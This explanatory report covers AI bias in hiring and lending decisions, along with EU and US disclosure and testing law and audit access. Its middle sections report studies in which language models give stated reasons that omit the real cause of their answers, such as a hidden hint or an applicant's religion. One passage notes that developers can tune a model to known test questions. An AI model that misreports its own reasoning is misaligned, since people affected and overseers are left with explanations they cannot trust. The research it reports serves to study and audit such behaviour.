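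Her second argument is that unreadable models are often no more accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items in a table. She gives a model with three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. A long form also creates more chances for clerical mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

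Rudin suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce unreadable models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, the added complexity gained.

She accepts the objections that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that a company would struggle to sell three rules anyone could copy. She thinks the extra work costs less than a flawed decision, but sees policy as the only solution to the commercial problem. Some object that people would game a published model, and she replies that a well-designed one would reward real improvement, such as becoming a more reliable borrower.

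A harder objection to answer is that people can understand every rule in a model and still misjudge the rules' combined effect. In research cited by Wachter and colleagues, restricting a model mainly to features that people considered fair made it slightly more racially biased and less accurate. A defendant's lawyer could see that the three-rule model uses age and sex, and object, but nobody could work out its error rates for Black and white defendants from the rules alone. Amsterdam's experience also suggests that a readable model still needs testing on real outcomes.

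The argument is also weaker for tasks that involve free text or images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, although she believes developers can make parts of those systems readable. Nobody has built a short list of rules that can read CVs as well as a language model. An employer could use a language model only to extract facts and then score them with a readable formula, but the extraction might be biased. Accurate readable models are often available for credit scores and risk assessments based on tables, so it seems reasonable to expect the seller of an unreadable one to justify it.

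### Why a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, and many produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before the answer. This text can influence the answer because the model processes what it has already written as it generates each new word. But the answer also depends on internal calculations that never appear in the text, and a model can generate a plausible argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

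*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for faithful reasoning. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every critical cause, and the steps must follow proper standards of reasoning. The paper describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Measurements of its internal activity showed that the model relied partly on a memorised shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, but when asked for its method, it described the school procedure of adding the digits and carrying the one.

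Barez and colleagues describe an influential experiment, published in 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen.

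In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar study on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. The researchers added hints to questions and counted how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs, the models mentioned an influential hint at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures from 2025 do not apply to every model. A keyword search found such mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A deployer that shows people only the final answer may hide a cause that appears in the reasoning text. The rates also depend on the scoring method, with three automated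 methods differing by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful, arguing that any short text must omit part of a huge calculation. In some models, more than half of the texts labelled unfaithful for omitting a hint counted as faithful under other tests. A larger computing budget raised the rate at which models mentioned hints, to as much as 90% in some settings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every model tested gave explanations of itself that helped an observer predict its answers to related questions.

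Stated reasons therefore contain real information, but an explanation that is incomplete rather than unfaithful can still hide discrimination. An explanation for refusing a loan can be accurate about debt and income and still omit the applicant's religion, which may be the one factor that would make the refusal unlawful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to reject a CV, may therefore be a difficult case, because a model may not need several paragraphs of reasoning to make them.

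### Biased decisions whose reasons never mention the attribute

Karvonen and Marks chose race and sex in advance as attributes to test, and found that models never mentioned them when explaining biased hiring decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for attributes that bias decisions. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested factors that might affect decisions. The software then made two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and the tested model decided on both. When the decisions differed, another language model checked whether the tested model's written reasons cited the factor. The researchers reported a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

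Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's other strengths in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

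The study covered seven models from 2025 and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations typical of Black Americans. In each case, the model's output usually did not mention the preference. Every unmentioned bias involving sex favoured women, and every one involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most of the effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In lending, three models favoured applicants with better English and two favoured a more formal writing style. Both biases could disadvantage immigrants, but a standard test that only swaps names would miss them.

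About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the smaller ones are uncertain. The models are also older than those in which Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias. A factor can be legitimate even if the model's explanation omits it, so the results identify factors to check further but do not prove discrimination.

Mentioning an attribute does not show whether it affected the decision either. For one concept related to race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the subject in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The software counted this as a mention and so excluded the factor from the list of unmentioned biases, even if it had affected the decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models using CVs designed for Singapore,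 found that asking models for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some of them.

### What interpretability research adds

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, separates that activity into thousands of components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this tool on two small Gemma 2 models reading hospital notes and found a component that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

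The researchers then strengthened this component and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients rated at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a component for white patients had little effect. The prompt told the models to state the patient's race first, and they usually gave it as Black, but none of the reasons that followed mentioned race. This shows that a model's written reasons can omit a cause that the researchers introduced themselves. Because the intervention was artificial, the figures don't measure how biased the models would be in a hospital.

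Developers who find a component may still be unable to use it to remove the bias. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the component reduced it to 46%. Switching it off worked less well on more realistic tasks with real clinical notes.

Internal measurements can also reveal a risk that ordinary bias tests miss. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model treated the two groups alike, but inside it the difference between them grew from layer to layer. Adding an amplified version of that difference back into the middle layers reversed almost all the decisions in one direction. This suggests that a change to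 the prompt or further training could make the model discriminate, though it does not show that the model does so in normal use. The researchers produced biased decisions in both ways. They could not trace the racial difference to specific components with sparse autoencoders.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected responses to realistic prompts, edited the prompts and recorded which edits changed the responses. An AI system then had to predict the effect of each edit. Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Their output usually contained the relevant concepts but almost never stated that one had caused the other. The same tools had helped in earlier tests with behaviours that researchers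 had planted, so success in those tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The study did not focus on bias.

The edits themselves were more informative. Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. Name-swapping tests work the same way, so they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Rejected applicants can rarely run such tests because they lack access to the deployer's system.

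## What the law requires developers to test, disclose and explain

Applicants who can't test a company's system may still have a legal right to find out why it rejected them. Other laws require companies to test their systems, keep records or publish information about a model. None of the main laws in the EU or the United States yet requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish bias results by group.

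Legislators postponed or rewrote several of these laws in 2025 and 2026, so older summaries often give the wrong dates. The table is current as of early December 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law. "High-risk" is the AI Act's term for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit.

| Rule | Main duty | Who owes it | Who gets the result | In force? |
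|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explain an automated decision | The organisation responsible for the data | The person affected | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the AI system's role in a decision | Deployer | The person affected | Since August 2, 2026, but probably without effect until December 2, 2027 |
| US credit denial notices | Give the main reasons | Lender | The rejected applicant | Yes |
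| California privacy rules | Give notice, explain and allow an opt-out | Deployer | The person affected | Compliance due January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Check for bias and document the system | Mainly the developer | Regulators and deployers, with some public information | No, December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit |
| AI Act, general-purpose rules | Document the model and summarise its training data | Developer | Regulators and business customers; the public gets the summary | Yes |
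| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disclose automated decisions and keep records | Mainly the deployer | Mainly the person affected | No, January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans and model reports | Developers of the largest models | The public and a state agency | Yes |
| California AB 2013 | Summarise training data | Developers of generative AI | The public | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Developers of the largest models | The public and a state office | No, January 1, 2027 |

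### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

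The word "solely" in Article 22 left a gap when one company calculated a score and another used it. A credit agency could argue that the bank made the decision, while the bank might be unable to explain a score it had bought. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract with someone. A company that produces scores can therefore owe an explanation to people who were never its customers. A score that plays only a small part in a human decision probably remains outside Article 22.

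A later Austrian case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court.

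An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data behind her score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

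The EU judges ruled that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she would be unlikely to understand it. She had to be able to tell which of her personal data the agency had used, and the agency could not use its system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. If the Austrian court confirmed that the agency's actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

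The judges suggested that a court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness, because a company may be able to choose from many true explanations. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation unrelated to the real calculation.

The ruling could help expose some kinds of discrimination. If a company used a woman's sex as an input, she should be able to find out. The ruling would help much less in detecting disparate impact, because a list of the data used in her case would not show whether the system gave women lower scores than men on average, or whether her postcode acted as a proxy for her ethnic background.

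Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that withholds information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges held that EU law requires this weighing in each case, so it does not allow an Austrian law that excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An applicant may still have to bring a case to benefit from the ruling.

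Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human took part in the decision. The right applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading a software-generated ranking, since Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply when a human is involved.

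It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, and Steptoe, another law firm, notes that duties the AI Act's recent amendments did not change keep their original dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies hiring and credit tools as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2, 2027. Until then, a deployer could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. No court appears to have settled this question.

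US law gives rejected borrowers a narrower but older right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse vague reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A notice may therefore list high debts and a short credit history without mentioning smaller factors, and it doesn't compare the applicant's treatment with anyone else's.

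California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules that cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that already uses automated technology for significant decisions in these areas has until January 1, 2027, to comply. It must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and, if they ask, explain the logic of the technology and how it used the output in their case. It doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them by having a person with real authority review each result. Whether the rules apply therefore depends heavily on how a company describes the human's role, as it does under New York City's audit law for hiring tools.

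### Testing for bias and keeping records

The AI Act has the most detailed testing duties, but they don't apply yet. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for deployers. The instructions must state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the particular groups on which deployers will use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces the Act with the Commission's draft changes marked.

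The Act sets no pass mark and doesn't specify which of the competing measures of fairness developers must use. A developer could compare error rates and leave out selection rates, much as COMPAS's developer relied on predictive parity. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical details, but their work is late.

Some results by group might become public. Developers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and for hiring and credit tools the public entry is due to include the instructions for use. A job applicant could then look up how well a tool performs for people like her without asking the employer. How often the instructions include these results will depend on how developers interpret "when appropriate".

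The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU said it delayed the duties because the technical standards were not ready and many member states had not set up the authorities that would check compliance. Under the original date, developers would have had to pay for compliance before the requirements were clear.

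The delay will last longer for systems already in use. If a developer puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling copies of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years with no duty under the Act to check it for bias. This exemption will matter less for tools that companies redesign often. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design never changes.

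The Omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems, but the EU recognised that deployers can also introduce bias and that other systems can discriminate. The new provision is expressly a permission and doesn't require anyone to test for bias. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request a high-risk system's documentation, but under the amended text they go through the authority that supervises the AI market, which must get the documents from the company if necessary.

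Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. They must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation must cover, where applicable, the methods they used to detect identifiable biases in their data. They must also give information to companies that build products on their models and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary is public, and it describes where the data came from but doesn't cover how the model treats people.

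Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, came out in July 2025, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They always have to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

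The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the final version, signatories are to consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for further systemic risks, so discrimination is still relevant, but a company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. The Code has limited legal force. According to the Omnibus, following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act.

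Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which went further than any other US state's law, would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. On May 14, 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that it also removes the earlier act's requirement to carry out impact assessments.

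The replacement deals with disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that it applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision, and that it requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers rights. Consumers are to receive information about adverse outcomes, which include a materially worse price or other term as well as reduced access to an opportunity or service, according to the definition quoted in Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). That definition seems broad enough to cover a low credit limit, the problem behind the Apple Card complaints, which federal law did not require to be explained.

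Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but it could be delayed because the attorney general must first finish writing the rules and xAI has challenged the law in court. Even if it starts on time, it will require that people be told when software contributed to a bad result, but it won't require anyone to check whether such results fall more heavily on one group. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a person relying on it would have to find evidence of that disparity herself.

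California encourages employers to test for bias and fix any they find, but does not require testing. Under state civil rights rules in force since October 1, 2025, an employer can be liable if its automated system has an unjustified disparate impact on a protected group. When someone brings a claim, the quality, scope and date of any bias testing count as evidence, as does the employer's response to the results. Failing to test can also count. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, but the test results stay private unless there is a dispute.

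### What developers of advanced models must publish

Some critics say that the newer laws on advanced models require information about catastrophes but very little about discrimination. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, mostly fits that description. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only the largest reach. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

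SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the dangers the law lists, such as help with making biological weapons, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If a model ranked women's CVs lower at thousands of companies and cost the women $2 billion in wages, that wouldn't qualify, because lost wages are not damage to property, the harm would come from many separate decisions, and hiring bias is not one of the listed dangers.

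SB 53 also requires developers to disclose general information about each new model, including its intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. A warning against using the model for hiring could help an employer, and the list of languages might alert some users to poor performance in their own. But the law doesn't require developers to test the model for bias, in hiring or otherwise, or to measure how well it performs in each language.

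New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that investigated the Apple Card, will oversee them. The department has experience testing for bias, but the RAISE Act concerns severe harm and doesn't require developers to give the department bias results.

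California's AB 2013, also in force since January 1, 2026, covers many more companies because it applies to developers of any size. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish a high-level summary of its training data, including the sources, the approximate amount, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. A reader might learn from the summary that a model was trained on very little text in some languages. But the developer doesn't have to say whether the people in the data resemble the people customers will use the model on, which an employer buying a hiring tool needs to know.

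The critics are therefore right about what these laws make public. Lawmakers can reply that discrimination was already illegal, whatever tool a company uses, while no earlier law made developers plan for a model that helps someone build a weapon. They can add that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan, so it makes sense to regulate the companies that do.

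The reply explains why the laws differ, but the public still has little evidence about bias. Discrimination law usually takes effect after the harm, when someone brings a claim, and applicants rarely have the figures they need to bring one. Legislators delayed or cut most of the rules that would have produced these figures. As of December 2026, California requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks, but the EU's duty to check hiring tools for bias does not take effect for another year, and Colorado has removed its duty to prevent discrimination.

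### The change in US federal policy

Meanwhile, President Trump's April 2025 order to federal agencies, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, even if everyone had an equal chance. In the White House's view, businesses then have to consider race and balance their results by race to avoid being sued, which is itself unfair to individuals.

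An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal an act of Congress. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected job applicant can still sue on that basis. But agencies have changed the cases they bring, the rules they write and the guidance they publish. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Six months later, it issued an opinion against the hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

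The largest change has been in credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule also deals with discouraging people from applying and with special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it does not change the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants.

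Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, while an equally accurate model would approve 58% and 50%, a ratio of 0.86. Under the old rule, the lender could be liable for keeping the first model even if it had a legitimate reason for using it, because a less discriminatory alternative was available. Lenders thus had a reason to measure the gap and search for better models. Under the new rule, the first model is lawful unless someone designed or applied its criteria as stand-ins for race in order to help or harm a group.

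The CFPB based the rule on "the best reading" of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which in its view prohibits only intentional discrimination. It decided that it did not need to consider the law's purpose because the wording was clear. It also argued that disparate-impact liability "encourages and, in some cases, may require" lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could be unconstitutional. Fear of liability, it added, might stop lenders from adopting policies that would widen access to credit.

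Two non-profits and two companies that test lending models for bias have sued to overturn the rule. In National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they point out that regulators had accepted disparate-impact claims in credit for about fifty years and that Congress rejected bills to abolish them in 1995 and 1997. They say that the CFPB gave no example of a lender forced into racial balancing, and that lenders had instead changed policies, such as those on non-taxable income and criminal records, which removed unnecessary barriers for applicants of every race.

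Some of the opposition came from business. A group whose members include Block, Chime and Upstart told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability provided a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". The complaint also cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as evidence that lenders may now stop looking for disparate impact, because the agency could treat any attempt to correct it as deliberate discrimination.

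The two testing companies, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have already lost work as lenders adapt to the rule. They need to show harm to sue, and the complaint's opening account of the loss gives no figures, so it is only modest evidence of a wider decline in testing. But a decline would be expected, because federal law never required lenders to publish bias tests, and much of their private testing was a response to the risk of liability.

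Lenders still have some legal reason to test their models for disparate impact. A legal analysis published by Mondaq warns them against abandoning disparate-impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still allow such claims. A mortgage lender therefore has a stronger reason to test its model than a credit card company in a state with no such law. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, notes that the plaintiffs challenging the CFPB's rule did not ask the court to suspend it while the case continues. Written arguments will run until January 12, 2027, and the blog expects the losing side to appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may agree with the CFPB.

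### Ideological neutrality in government AI

The administration does require disclosure about ideological bias. Its July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must seek the truth, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. As an example of the bias it targets, the order describes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them.

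A developer can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and does not normally have to hand over the model itself. In guidance that December, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents such as model cards from their suppliers. These disclosures go to the agency buying the model, which may not publish them. They could still affect the models other customers get, since few developers want to maintain a separate one for the government.

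The order partly overlaps with discrimination law's idea of fairness, since it opposes discrimination by race or sex. But it also opposes concepts such as unconscious bias and intersectionality, which researchers use when they test for stereotypes or for errors concentrated among Black women. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would push developers to abandon work on reducing bias and make their models less accurate. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published the same week, recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk-management framework.

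A model can meet the neutrality principle and still rank CVs unfairly, so an agency that wants to know whether a model treats applicants equally would have to request a separate test for that. Supporters of the principle are right that a model can distort facts in an attempt to seem inclusive, and a buyer is entitled to ask for accuracy.

### Overriding state laws and the September accord

In December 2025 the president also ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to identify and challenge state AI laws. In the order, he singled out Colorado's original law, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid different results for different groups. The administration makes the same objection to disparate impact. The objection has some force if a developer changes a true statement to please a regulator, but much less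 when a model predicts who will succeed in a job, because the prediction may be wrong and the employer's records may reflect past discrimination.

The order did not cancel any state law, which only Congress, the courts or the states can do. But it may have influenced Colorado. Skadden thinks the state probably replaced its law in response to such developments, and Goodwin also mentions the EU's decision to delay the AI Act and wider concern about overregulation. California's laws remain in force.

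The administration's own plan for advanced AI relies on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

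The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Developers run most of the tests in their own system cards, so the auditors could add independent checks. But the standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January. Unless those standards mention discrimination, an auditor could approve a company's controls without looking at any results broken down by race, sex, age or disability.

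## What outsiders may inspect and the reasons given for secrecy

An outside auditor can report only on what a company lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing how much access the auditor had. These are the main levels they distinguish, with what each can add on fairness:

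| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Whether changing a name changes the result in the cases tried |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Whether the model internally distinguishes people by race or sex, and how easily further training brings out a bias |
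| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, internal test results and details of how customers use the system | Where a bias came from, whom it affects and what the developer knew about it |

Grey-box access lets the auditor see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

### What each level can show

Black-box tests can prove that a bias exists by finding inputs that trigger it, but if they find none, that result applies only to the cases the auditor tried. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Queries alone also can't guarantee that the auditor is testing the same system the public uses.

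*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box access more favourably. Queries give concrete evidence about a particular system, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The paper treats them as the minimum for a useful audit but does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

A name-swapping test can't detect disparate impact from a neutral rule, such as a penalty for career breaks, which women have more often. Fairness auditors therefore often need records of real applicants or a realistic substitute.

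White-box access lets auditors check a model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier trained on the chatbot's internal activity can't predict whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a model registers applicants' race when it processes CVs. But finding that it does would be weak evidence of discrimination, since the mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann studied distinguished Black from white names internally and still treated the applicants alike.

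Documents can direct an auditor to likely problems. If they show that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which social biases to look for first. Internal reports also record how the developer responded when it found a problem, which an auditor can't learn by querying the model. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documents such as model cards.

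### How many applications a black-box test needs

Suppose a screening tool selects 10% of applications under typically white names and 8% under typically Black names, an impact ratio of 0.80. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of applications needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{(0.10 - 0.08)^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

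The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Tools that select few people are the hardest to test. With selection rates of 50% and 40%, the impact ratio would be 0.80, and about 385 applications per group would be enough to detect the difference.

The formula treats the two groups as separate samples. If the applications come in pairs that differ only in the name, a tester can compare the decisions within each pair and may need far fewer applications. For example, if the tool selects only the white name in 3% of pairs and only the Black name in 1%, about 780 pairs would be enough. The tester can't know those percentages in advance, so it is cautious to plan for 3,200.

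Sending 6,400 applications to a language model through its developer's interface is cheap, but sending them to an employer would mean inventing thousands of applicants, and the employer would probably notice. A real job seeker can't send that many applications to either the model or the employer.

### Researchers' routes to access

Companies' terms of service can deter researchers even from black-box tests, because developers can threaten to sue people who deliberately provoke harmful output, or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers not to take legal action against researchers doing good-faith work in the public interest, and not to close their accounts. Researchers would have to follow established practices for reporting security flaws. The paper's most important condition is that companies should not have sole discretion over what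 counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did under their policies at the time.

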